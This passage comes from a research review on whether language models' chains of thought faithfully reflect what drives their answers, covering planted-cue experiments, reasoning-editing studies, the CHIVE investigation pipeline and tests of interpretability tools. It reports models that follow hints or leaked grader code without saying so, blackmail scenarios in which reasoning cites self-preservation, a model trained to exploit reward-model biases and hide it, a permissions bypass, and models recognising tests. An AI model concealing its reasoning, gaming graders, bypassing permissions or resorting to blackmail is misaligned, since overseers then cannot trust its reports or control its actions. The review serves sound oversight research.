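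Chen, Benton and colleagues tested reasoning models, which companies train to think at length before answering. Their six cues were a user's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, a black square beside the cued option, an answer key in the question's metadata, leaked grading code, and a message about unauthorized access to the system. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the cue's influence in 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 percent. Chains of thought that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

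Young then tested 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using similar cues. The admission rate averaged 69.7 percent and ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size made little difference. Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, scored 56.3 and 81.0 percent.

The results depended a lot on the kind of cue and on the judge. Young's main judge was Claude Sonnet 4, which decided whether the reasoning depended on the cue. A second method searched the chains for telltale phrases such as "professor believes" and sent only the chains without them to a panel of three models.

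| Cue | Cases | Admission, Claude judge (%) | Admission, phrase search and panel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this option before | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Metadata lists this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automated grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone took the answer from a database without permission | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |

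The sixth cue moved the target option to the top of the list. It changed too few answers for a useful comparison.

For the professor cue, the two methods differ by 43 percentage points. Much of this gap probably comes from chains of thought that mention the professor but argue for the answer on other grounds, which the phrase search counts as admissions. Such a mention is enough to make a reader suspicious, but it doesn't show that the professor's opinion changed the answer, so whether it should count depends on what the reader needs.

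Differences like this also make studies hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's study, nearly twice the 39 percent it scored in the Anthropic one. Young's cues were more explicit, which may explain part of the difference, but the choice of judge may explain more. *Hint Based CoT Faithfulness Evals Still Mostly Work*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, used two models to judge the same DeepSeek-R1 transcripts. Claude 3 Opus, which is closer in age to the Anthropic study, gave a rate near the published figure. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 identified far more admissions. Nobody had labeled the transcripts by hand, so we can't tell which judge was right.

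Young also searched for cue-related keywords in the models' reasoning and final responses. The keywords appeared in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning traces but only 28.6 percent of the responses. Young interprets this as the models suppressing what they had recognized. A more mundane explanation is that final responses to multiple-choice questions are often short and don't repeat the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the response will miss most acknowledgments of the cue.

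### What the admission rate leaves out

The design gives the experimenter a known cause, which most other tests of explanations lack, but it tests only that cause. A chain of thought that mentions the professor's influence would pass even if it were wrong about everything else. Researchers have also found unfaithful reasoning in ordinary conversations, where no one had planted anything.

How often models acknowledge even planted cues depends on the setup. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) found that models more often recorded a decision to follow a user's preference when the user stated it in a message than when it appeared in a software tool's output. They also did so more often when the preference was explicit than when it was implied.

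How often a model acknowledges following a cue also depends on whether the cue is correct. The LessWrong replication tested thirty models, and all of them acknowledged following wrong cues more often than correct ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. Some apparent cases of following a correct cue are misleading, because a model that got a question wrong the first time may get it right the second time without help. When the experimenters dropped questions that the model sometimes solved unaided, the gap fell to 19 points but remained in every model. A model that receives a correct cue can usually find a good argument for the answer, and perhaps has less need to mention the cue. Studies that use only wrong cues may therefore overestimate how often models would acknowledge following correct ones.

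The admission rate doesn't penalize false admissions, in which a model's explanation attributes the answer to a cue that had no effect. The rate includes only cases in which the cue changed the answer, so a model that attributed every answer to the cue would score 100 percent. The original mention test had the same flaw, since a model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole question. A fairer score would subtract the rate of false admissions.

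Mehta tried to measure how often models report hints that aren't there. When the prompt told models to check for hints and report them, they appeared to report one in 68.2 percent of 220 trials that contained none. The true figure is probably lower, because Mehta counted reports by searching for words such as "hint", "tag" and "notice", with no human check, and a response like "I notice no hints" would match. The experiment shows that studies need to count false admissions, but doesn't establish how common they are. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use cued and uncued questions to train models, which makes false admissions more important to catch.

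Mehta's headline result, that models acknowledged only 20.7 percent of hints without being asked, is also not comparable with Young's 69.7 percent, because it covers every question with a hint, including those where the model ignored the hint. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly explained what GDP stands for and didn't mention a tag that marked another option as verified, but the tag hadn't changed its answer.

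### Whether models still follow the cues

The design stops working if models ignore the cues, because no cases remain after the third step. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 said that the model used such cues much less than its predecessors and "in some settings essentially not at all". A later report called the company's best tests of this kind "unworkable" on recent models.

The LessWrong replication suggests this was premature. Recent Claude models followed wrong cues less often than the ones in the 2025 study, but all still followed some. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never followed a user's opinion, but it followed the black squares on 24 percent of questions where they marked a wrong option, and leaked grading code influenced it more than any other cue. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were among the most easily influenced of the thirty models, and they rarely mentioned the cues they followed.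 How rarely they did so is less certain, because OpenAI releases only a summary of the reasoning, and the summary may leave out a mention of the cue.

The admission rate also becomes harder to interpret as models follow fewer cues. A model that follows 40 percent of cues and admits three quarters of them follows a cue without admitting it on 10 percent of questions. A model that follows 5 percent and admits none does so on only 5 percent of questions, even though its admission rate is worse. The study of preference cues deals with this by reporting the share of all cued questions on which the model follows the cue without recording it.

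### The dispute over unmentioned hints

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimate that almost a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought treat them as a way to interpret models. They argue against this practice, and the low rates at which models mention using planted hints are part of the wider case against it.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that an unmentioned hint shows that the reasoning is incomplete, but not that it is false. Many parts of a network compute at once, so any account of a few paragraphs has to leave things out. If five considerations affected a model's answer and it lists only four, what it says about those four may still be accurate.

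One of their arguments is that models often do mention the hint if they get more chances. They sampled 128 chains of thought for each question and estimated the probability that at least one of $k$ chains mentions the hint. If $c$ of the $n$ chains that followed the hint also mention it, the estimate is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For Gemma 3 4B, this reached nearly 0.9 at $k = 16$ when the hint was a professor's opinion. Zaman and Srivastava take the steady rise as evidence that the reasoning reflects the hint throughout but only sometimes mentions it.

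This is weak evidence, because the formula can never fall as $k$ grows. A model that mentioned the professor at random in 13 percent of its chains would reach 89 percent over 16 attempts. For hints in metadata or black squares, the smaller models' curves stayed nearly flat, but we would expect this if they hardly ever mentioned those hints. Also, only 36 percent of the mentions the judge found were real, and such errors accumulate when a single mention among many chains is enough to count. A high rate over 16 attempts also doesn't help someone who reads only one chain of thought.

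Their second argument is stronger. They measured whether reasoning that doesn't mention the hint still carries its influence. Let $x$ be the original question and $x_h$ the question with the hint, and let $c$ and $c_h$ be the chains of thought that the model writes for each. If $p(x, c)$ is the probability of the hinted answer given a question and a chain, the two effects, averaged over questions, are

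$$\text{direct} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c) \qquad \text{indirect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

The direct effect comes from showing the model the hint while keeping the old reasoning. The indirect effect comes from giving it the new reasoning without the hint. For the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was positive for all three small models on all three sets of questions, so some of the hint's influence on the answer came through the reasoning. With metadata hints, which give the answer outright, the direct effect was generally larger.

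Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) give the other side's best reply in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*. They accept the distinction but treat completeness as part of faithfulness. By their definition, reasoning is faithful if it contains enough to determine the answer, captures everything in the prompt that bears on the answer, and the model actually uses it. Their standard example of incomplete reasoning is reasoning that doesn't mention a decisive hint.

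Much of this is a disagreement about a word, but the type of omission matters. All explanations leave out minor influences, but in the hint experiments the model gave a different answer without the hint, so the omitted factor decided the outcome. A doctor who asks a model for a diagnosis would want to know that a colleague's guess in the notes had changed it, even if every medical fact in the reasoning was correct. Zaman and Srivastava are right that the omission doesn't make those facts false or irrelevant. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* that a complete record of the model's thinking is a very high bar and that most safety analyses may not need one.

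### Editing the reasoning instead of the prompt

A second design keeps the question the same and edits the chain of thought. If the answer doesn't change when the experimenter deletes or corrupts the reasoning, the model probably didn't need that reasoning.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran the classic tests of edited reasoning on an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. In another, they replaced a sentence with a mistaken one and let the model continue. One question stated that 30 percent of "Huhulians" own a TV and that 24 percent of those own at least four, and asked what share of all Huhulians own at least four. The model correctly reasoned that 24 percent of 30 percent is 7.2 percent. When they changed the 24 to 20 in its reasoning,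 the model calculated 6 percent, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67 percent.

The first two columns of numbers below show how often the answer changed, averaged over the points where the experimenters cut or corrupted the reasoning.

| Task | Cutting the reasoning | Inserting a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
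| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

On school science questions, the model almost always gave the same answer even when its reasoning was changed. It relied on its reasoning much more on the logic questions, though writing it out hardly improved its accuracy. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models relied less on their reasoning on most tasks, perhaps because they could do more of the tasks without it.

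Recent work supports the idea that difficulty is the deciding factor. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that Google's Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly, corrupted one step of its reasoning and had the model continue from there.

| Task | Accuracy before the edits (%) | Ignored the error (%) | Corrected it explicitly (%) | Ended with a wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
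| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| MMLU | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |

The mathematics edits changed numbers and operations, while the other edits changed statements, so Jia and Mu also tried each kind of edit on the other kind of task. Changing statements led to wrong answers in 6.5 percent of cases on GSM8K, while changing numbers did so in 64.5 percent on the multistep arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard. Task difficulty therefore seems to matter more than the type of edit.

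The last column may overstate how often the model followed the error on hard tasks. A model that was barely right the first time can get the answer wrong the second time for reasons unrelated to the error. Human reviewers checked one group of BIG-Bench Hard cases that a simple rule had labeled as following the error, and they reclassified 40 percent as ignoring it. The split between ignoring and correcting an error is even less certain, because it changed greatly with the judge's instructions.

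Another drawback of inserted text is that the model might never have written it. Macar and colleagues compared sentences written by people or taken from other chains of thought with sentences the model produced at that point. They used a scenario in which models sometimes blackmail an executive, and inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern. Sentences from outside changed the rate of blackmail only slightly and unpredictably, while the model's own sentences had much larger effects. So when an inserted mistake has no effect, the model may be ignoring it because it came from outside, and could still depend on its own reasoning.

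Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure how much each step in a model's reasoning changes the probability of its final answer. They do this without inserting anything, by rerunning the model 50 times from each point in the reasoning. In one geometry problem, a step that began "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup" made no difference. A later step with nearly the same opening, which questioned the coordinates of a point, raised the probability from about 52 to 94 percent. Language models that read the reasoning identified the influential steps better than a simple baseline, but far from reliably. On easier sets of questions, more chains of thought contained no influential step, which agrees with Jia and Mu's results.

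### Used reasoning and accurate reasoning

These experiments test whether the model uses the text, not whether the text is accurate, and Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that either can be true without the other. For example, a model might ignore its written arithmetic because it has already done the same arithmetic internally, in which case the text would accurately describe the computation but go unused.

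Macar and colleagues studied how a hint can influence a model's answer when its chain of thought never mentions the hint. They added a professor's wrong suggestion to questions for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and selected 40 chains of thought that led to the suggested answer without mentioning the professor. They then copied the opening sentences of each chain into a prompt with the same question but no suggestion, and let the model finish the chain 100 times. The model chose the professor's answer more often when they copied more of the chain, and the increase was usually gradual.

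The text of the reasoning alone pushed the model toward the wrong answer, so the model was clearly using it. But someone reading that text would not learn about the professor's suggestion. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning" because the suggestion seems to influence many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30 percent less often when the prompt contained a suggestion.

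This result also complicates the dispute over unmentioned hints. Jia, Benton and Easley define reasoning as complete if a reader of the text can predict the answer almost as well without the prompt as with it. Nudged reasoning could come close to meeting that definition without mentioning the hint, because the text already reflects the hint's effect. Measuring how information flows through the text therefore can't replace checking what the text contains.

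In the blackmail scenario, some chains of thought included sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". When Macar and colleagues removed these sentences and kept similar ones from reappearing, the models' decisions hardly changed. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect. The experiment gives little support for the idea that self-preservation drove the decisions, even though some chains of thought stated it as a reason.

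### Removing shared concepts from activations

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, look for the connection between reasoning and answer inside the network. They run the model once without a chain of thought and once with it, and keep the questions where both runs give the same answer. A sparse autoencoder then lists the features active in each run at the point where the model answers. Wang and colleagues treat these features as concepts. They subtract the ones that appear in both lists from the activations of the run without reasoning, and measure how far the probability of the answer falls:

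$$\Delta p = P(\hat{y} \mid r) - P(\hat{y} \mid r')$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the answer, and $r$ and $r'$ are the activations before and after the subtraction. A large drop means the direct answer depended on concepts that were also active after the model had reasoned.

Across five models with up to 9 billion parameters, removing the shared concepts lowered the probability substantially, while removing the same number of randomly chosen unshared concepts barely changed it. The amount of overlap between the lists poorly predicted the size of the drop. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median drop only about 8 percent more often than cases in general, so finding the same concepts active in both runs isn't enough.

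Wang and colleagues interpret a larger drop as a sign of more faithful reasoning. But because both runs are about to give the same answer, the shared concepts may include the answer itself. Deleting a feature that represents "the answer is B" would make B less likely no matter how the model reached it or what the reasoning contained. Wang and colleagues also found that some important shared concepts never appear in the written reasoning. Their measure, like the edits to the text, can therefore give a high score to reasoning that leaves out something important.

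### Tracing an unmentioned suggestion

*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, October 2026) combined a planted cue with edits inside the network. The study used posts in which people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The cue was one sentence in which the user suggests that the post's author was wrong and asks what the model thinks. It lowered accuracy from 76.2 to 72.6 percent for Gemma 4 E4B, and from 72.3 to 62.5 percent for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. A keyword search followed by manual checks found that Gemma mentioned the suggestion in at least 4 of 500 responses and DeepSeek in 113. These counts include responses that the suggestion may not have changed, so they aren't admission rates in Young's sense.

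Im and colleagues investigated where the suggestion acted by adding it to the prompt or removing it while keeping the response fixed. They compared the model's next-word probabilities at each position in the response, so random differences between separately written responses couldn't affect the comparison. They then trained a small network to edit the model's activations so that its predictions with one prompt resembled those with the other. The edits that mattered most were often at the words of the final question, or at line breaks, indentation and punctuation.

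The small network might have found a route that the original model doesn't use, so Im and colleagues copied the model's own activations at those positions from one version of the prompt to the other. This removed 16.2 percent of the difference in predictions for Gemma and 19.3 percent for DeepSeek, well over what copying the same number of random positions removed. In an example about a passenger who complained about a delayed flight, removing the suggestion's influence made the model more likely to describe the passenger as "unfairly" treated than as "dismissed".

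So the suggestion changed how the model framed the story even where the text never referred to it. Some of that influence passed through tokens that carry no meaning for a reader, but more than 80 percent of the difference remains unexplained. Keeping the response fixed also excludes the gradual effect that Macar and colleagues observed, in which a hint changes one sentence and that sentence changes the next.

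## Investigations of unexpected behavior in real conversations

Real prompts contain many causes of a model's behavior that, unlike a planted hint, the experimenter doesn't know in advance. Karvonen and colleagues built an automated pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to find some of them. They used it to collect thousands of behaviors, including the `randomNum` error. In another case, a user asked the model to convert code to MATLAB, and it replaced the user's data with a sine wave. It did the same with other MATLAB prompts but never with R or JavaScript. In a third case, the model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because of the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". The story stayed a comedy when the investigator changed "I'm hooked on" to "I love".

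### The four steps

1. **Sample.** The researchers run the target model 30 times on each of 4,714 prompts. About nine in ten come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads all the responses to a prompt and rates how unexpected the behavior is, from 1 to 5. Behaviors go forward if they score at least 3 and occur in at least 30 percent of responses. Opus also writes the yes/no question that will measure the behavior from then on.
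3. **Investigate.** An Opus agent thinks of possible causes and edits the prompt to test them, usually 10 to 15 times. The target model responds 30 times to each edited prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers the yes/no question for every response.
4. **Verify.** Opus reviews the experiments and rates from 1 to 10 how well they support the agent's explanation. The researchers average five of these ratings and keep the investigations that reach 8.

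Screening took the most manual work. The screener chose dull and repetitive behaviors when given only written criteria, so the researchers revised its instructions many times and added a pool of 185 examples. CHIVE's collection therefore reflects the researchers' idea of what is surprising and isn't a random sample of what models do.

An investigation costs about $1.90 in fees for the Claude models: $0.20 for screening, $0.96 for the experiments and $0.75 for verification. Running the target model costs extra. The researchers think one rating would probably be enough instead of five, which would cut the cost of verification by 80 percent. With Qwen3.5-397B as the investigator, successful investigations cost less than a tenth as much.

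### The `randomNum` investigation in full

The agent tried other edits on Gemma's error besides renaming `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`. The table shows how often Gemma still gave the wrong range.

| Edit | Wrong range (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 87 |
| Rename the parameters `a` and `b` | 3 |
| Rename only `max`, to `a` | 17 |
| Rename only `min`, to `offset` | 7 |
| Rename them `multiplier` and `offset` | 10 |
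| Rename them `range` and `offset` | 20 |
| Rename them `upper` and `lower` | 57 |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93 |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73 |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43 |

Changing either name removed most of the error. Someone who had tried only the third or only the fourth edit would have blamed just `max` or just `min`, respectively. With both results, the agent could conclude that the two names together cause Gemma's error.

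The agent's written report is less reliable than its measurements. The agent considered whether Gemma was avoiding mention of a bug to stay helpful, and marked this hypothesis "refuted" because the error persisted when the prompt asked for bugs. But that request halved the error rate, a drop of 44 percentage points. The request may only have made Gemma read the code more carefully, but such a large drop is a poor reason to rule the hypothesis out.

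Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong or to miss important causes, so they don't use them as ground truth for scoring. Every label in their evaluations comes from a measured change in behavior. A weak investigator therefore can't produce wrong labels by misunderstanding a behavior, although it may choose less interesting edits.

### Turning experiments into true and false claims

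The researchers take up to four edits from each investigation and turn each into a claim that the edit changes the behavior's rate by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 points and false if it moved the rate by at most 15. The edit involving the request to look for bugs moved the rate by 44 points, so it would not produce a claim of either kind.

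The false claims aren't obviously false, because each comes from a hypothesis the agent thought was worth testing. The model that describes the edit doesn't see what the edit did, so that the description doesn't give away the result.

Three filters then remove claims that would make poor test questions:

- The first removes behaviors with a vague cause. If a story's heroine changes from Sarah to Anna after any small edit to the prompt, the change is real but nobody could be expected to predict it. A language model rates how concrete each cause is from 1 to 4, and claims below 3 are dropped.
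- The second removes results that depend on exact wording. An agent implements the described edit again, for example by changing an athlete to a musician, and the claim stays only if the result recurs. About 90 percent do.
- The third removes edits that changed several things at once, which is about another 10 percent.

For Gemma-3-27B, 1,408 investigations yielded 4,433 claims. The first filter and balancing the numbers of true and false claims reduced these to 1,637, and the other two filters reduced them to 1,294. The most capable target model, Qwen3.5-397B, had the fewest claims from the same prompts (1,076) because fewer of its odd behaviors had a concrete cause. Rarer behaviors are also underrepresented, since an edit that eliminates a behavior found in 40 percent of responses still falls short of the 50-point threshold.

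### A test of three interpretability tools

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test tools that read a model's activations. A predictor receives the conversation and one claim, and gives the probability that the claim is true. The transcript-only baseline stops there, and corresponds to the no-explanation baseline in other studies. The other predictors can also call one of three tools up to five times:

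- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples, such as guessing the text just before or after the point where an activation came from.
- A natural-language autoencoder consists of two models. One describes an activation in a few paragraphs and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), who introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, rewarded the first model for descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.
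- A sparse autoencoder lists the 15 most active features at each position in the text, with a short description of each. How good such descriptions are is a separate question with its own scoring methods.

The predictors could read activations but not change anything. Editing the prompt would mean running the experiment whose result they were supposed to predict, and changing activations comes close to that. The rule therefore excludes methods such as that of Im and colleagues, who copied activations from one version of a prompt to another.

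The table gives the AUROC for claims about Gemma-3-27B. AUROC is the chance that a predictor assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
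| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of the tools made Gemini considerably worse. The results were similar when measured by accuracy. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 percent on false ones. Its overall accuracy fell from about 73.5 to 71.5 percent.

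The researchers tried several ways to make the tools useful, but none produced a benefit. They allowed Opus between 2 and 10 calls per claim and between 16 and 64 positions per call, and the change in AUROC stayed between −0.012 and +0.004. For short conversations, they supplied the autoencoder's description of every token, so that Opus couldn't choose the wrong positions. They also had Claude Fable 5 optimize the prompts and settings for each tool overnight. Switching the target model to Qwen3-8B or using all 4,433 unfiltered Gemma claims didn't help either. The tools might still have a very small benefit, too small to detect with 1,294 claims.

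### Why the tools didn't help

The predictors did use the tools' output. On the `randomNum` claim, the natural-language autoencoder described Gemma as "likely generating a random integer between min and max". Karvonen and colleagues report in their announcement that this description helped the predictor attribute the behavior to the parameter names. In other cases, unhelpful or misleading output offset such benefits.

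Each claim links some part of the prompt to a behavior. The tools' output nearly always mentioned both, but both were already in the transcript, and the predictor had to judge whether one caused the other. A language model searched the natural-language autoencoder's output for explicit statements of such a link and found them for 3 of 479 true claims (0.6 percent). Searching the output for every position in the transcript, not only those the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2 percent.

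Weaker clues were common. In a second search, a model that didn't know which claims were true found output supporting the proposed link for 47 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones. On their own, these clues predicted the right answer with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for reading the transcript. Adding them to the transcript-only prediction improved it by 0.001, so any useful information in them was apparently already in the conversation.

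When a tool changed the predictor's answer, the new answer was usually "this edit will have no effect". This was true of more than 80 percent of the changes caused by the natural-language autoencoder. Two examples from earlier runs suggest why. In one, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The proposed edit added a reminder that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions never distinguished between models that generate text and models that don't, so the predictor answered, correctly, that the reminder would have no effect.

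In the other example, the prompt was a tabloid headline about a *Gilligan's Island* star who "Gave The Crew More Than Expected", and Gemma wrote about secret charitable donations. The proposed edit changed "Crew" to "Fans". The description of the activation at "Crew" didn't mention charity, so the predictor became more confident that the edit would have no effect, but the edit eliminated the charity story. The predictor made the same inference from missing information in both examples and had no way to determine when it was safe.

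Output can also be plausible but wrong. A user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user hadn't mentioned. Editing the default setting of an unrelated tool confirmed that Gemma had copied the name from there. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions were about listing famous streamers. The predictor that had only the transcript identified where the name appeared and got the claim right, while the one with the descriptions got it wrong.

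Both kinds of tool that produce text are known to give false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise trusting the general themes of a description more than its specifics, especially themes that recur at several positions. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, list hallucination and vagueness as important problems for oracles. They also warn that oracles are hard to evaluate, because one may seem to reveal what a model is thinking when it is only recovering the input text. CHIVE's comparison deals with this problem because the baseline predictor also has the text.

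### Success on models with implanted quirks

The null result is surprising because tools of this kind had done well in auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a secret and investigators try to uncover it. In one game, researchers trained Gemma 2 9B to hint at a secret word without stating it. The activation oracle identified the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier tool that uses the model's internals.

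Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a more complicated hidden behavior. Its training data described an invented Oxford study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit many of those biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. Agents with a natural-language autoencoder could work out the reason for this behavior without seeing the training data, and the autoencoder's output sometimes explicitly mentioned the Oxford study.

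Karvonen and colleagues attribute the contrast to where the relevant information is. An implanted secret appears in the activations as a concept unrelated to the conversation, so an investigator can look at which concepts are active just before the model responds and pick out those the prompt doesn't mention. This doesn't work for an ordinary mistake, because its cause is part of the prompt, along with hundreds of other words that are also in the activations.

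This is a good explanation, but the two kinds of test also measure different things. The goal of an auditing game is to find something hidden in a model, while a CHIVE claim is about whether a particular edit would change a particular behavior. A tool that is good at identifying concepts might fail to predict the effects of edits, even for a model with an implanted quirk. Testing the same kind of claim on models with and without implanted quirks would show how much of the difference is due to the implanting.

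The contrast is also weaker for sparse autoencoders than for the other tools. They didn't reliably help in the Haiku game. They helped in an earlier version of the game, but only when their own training data included documents about the invented study.

Some researchers defend the tools as a source of ideas that other experiments can check. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural-language autoencoders in this way. In one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The autoencoders' descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated responses.

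Karvonen and colleagues described each behavior to two older Claude models without giving the cause, and asked for five hypotheses. In all four cases, both models listed the correct cause among their first three hypotheses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. So researchers may not have needed the tool to think of the cause, but there were only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers.

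### Whether the result applies to harder questions

Karvonen and colleagues defend the test as a proxy, accepting that predicting an edit's effect isn't useful in itself when the edit can simply be run. Companies use interpretability tools for questions that are difficult to check in any other way, such as whether a model behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested. Since the answers to those questions are unknown, the tools' reliability has to be measured on similar questions with known answers. On this view, if a tool fails on these easier questions, that is a bad sign for its use on the harder ones.

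How bad a sign this is depends on how similar CHIVE's questions are to the others these tools are used to answer. Most CHIVE behaviors are simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. A model that writes code to fool a grader may represent what it is doing more distinctly, which would make it easier for a tool to detect. Anthropic's published reports on its models also tend to include claims about what a model believed, such as that it "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". Karvonen and colleagues point out that this claim is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions without that belief, which is a prediction about an edit. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive. They also note that most of the case studies in these reports don't include what a reader could have concluded from the transcript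 alone.

Samuel Marks, one of the researchers, gave his own view in a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the announcement. He considers the test fair and the result a reason to think less of the tools, but he had never expected them to be most useful for behaviors like those in CHIVE, which by design all depend on something in the prompt that is easy to edit. He is more hopeful about cases where editing is difficult. For example, finding out whether a model refrained from killing someone because it recognized a test would require a version of the scenario that seems real, which is very hard to write.

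Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their autoencoder's descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6 more often mentioned being tested in evaluations than in ordinary use, and usually did so less often when they rewrote the evaluations to be more realistic. In a scenario where Opus could have blackmailed an engineer and didn't, one description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". This is reasonable evidence that Opus recognized the test, but it doesn't show that Opus would have resorted to blackmail if it hadn't recognized it. In CHIVE, the tools failed to help with this kind of question.

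Results from a different setting are not encouraging either. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* compared ways of detecting lies, sycophancy and cheating in Qwen3.6-27B, in cases where the transcript often doesn't reveal the problem. An activation oracle had an average AUROC of 0.796, lower than the 0.828 of a more capable model that only read the transcripts.

It is also unclear how much the tools could have improved on the baseline. Some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without running them, so the best achievable score is unknown. It is probably at least a little above the baseline, because on unfiltered claims about two Qwen models, versions of those models trained on CHIVE data scored 0.015 and 0.033 higher than Opus did when predicting from the transcript.

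The experiment also doesn't show why the tools failed. The activations might contain the link between cause and behavior, in which case better tools could find it. Otherwise, researchers would have to study the network's weights and the connections between its parts.

### Unfaithful reasoning without planted hints

The main experiments used models that answer without reasoning first. Karvonen and colleagues also ran the pipeline on Qwen3-8B with its reasoning turned on, and found misleading chains of thought even though nobody had planted a hint.

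One prompt listed 14 television shows and asked the model to choose two and write a short story about them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity ("a big hit, so that's a good one"). *Phineas and Ferb* was first on the list. When the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose it in 4 of 30 responses. That is close to the 14 percent expected from picking two shows at random, so there is little sign that its popularity mattered. Putting an obscure show first would be a further check.

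In the second example, the model's reasoning omitted the cause instead of giving a wrong one. A user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was "the world's first fascist dictator". The model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. In 27 of the 30, it planned the timeline in its reasoning without considering how to portray him, and in the other three it stated his neutrality as a fact. When the investigator replaced his name with an invented one, the peace-seeking description appeared in only 3 responses. The model's knowledge of the real Wilson had overridden the request, but its reasoning gave readers no warning of this.

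The researchers chose these examples by hand and don't estimate how common such cases are. On average, visible reasoning may well help a predictor. The transcript-only AUROC was 0.87 with reasoning and 0.81 without it, though the two sets of claims differed. The three tools again did not improve predictions, even on the 933 claims where the baseline predictor was unsure.

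## Training models to predict and explain their own behavior

Every edit an experimenter runs produces a measured result that can serve as training data. Several groups have used these results to train models to predict how an edit would change the models' own answers, or to write explanations that let someone else predict the change.

### Self-knowledge without training

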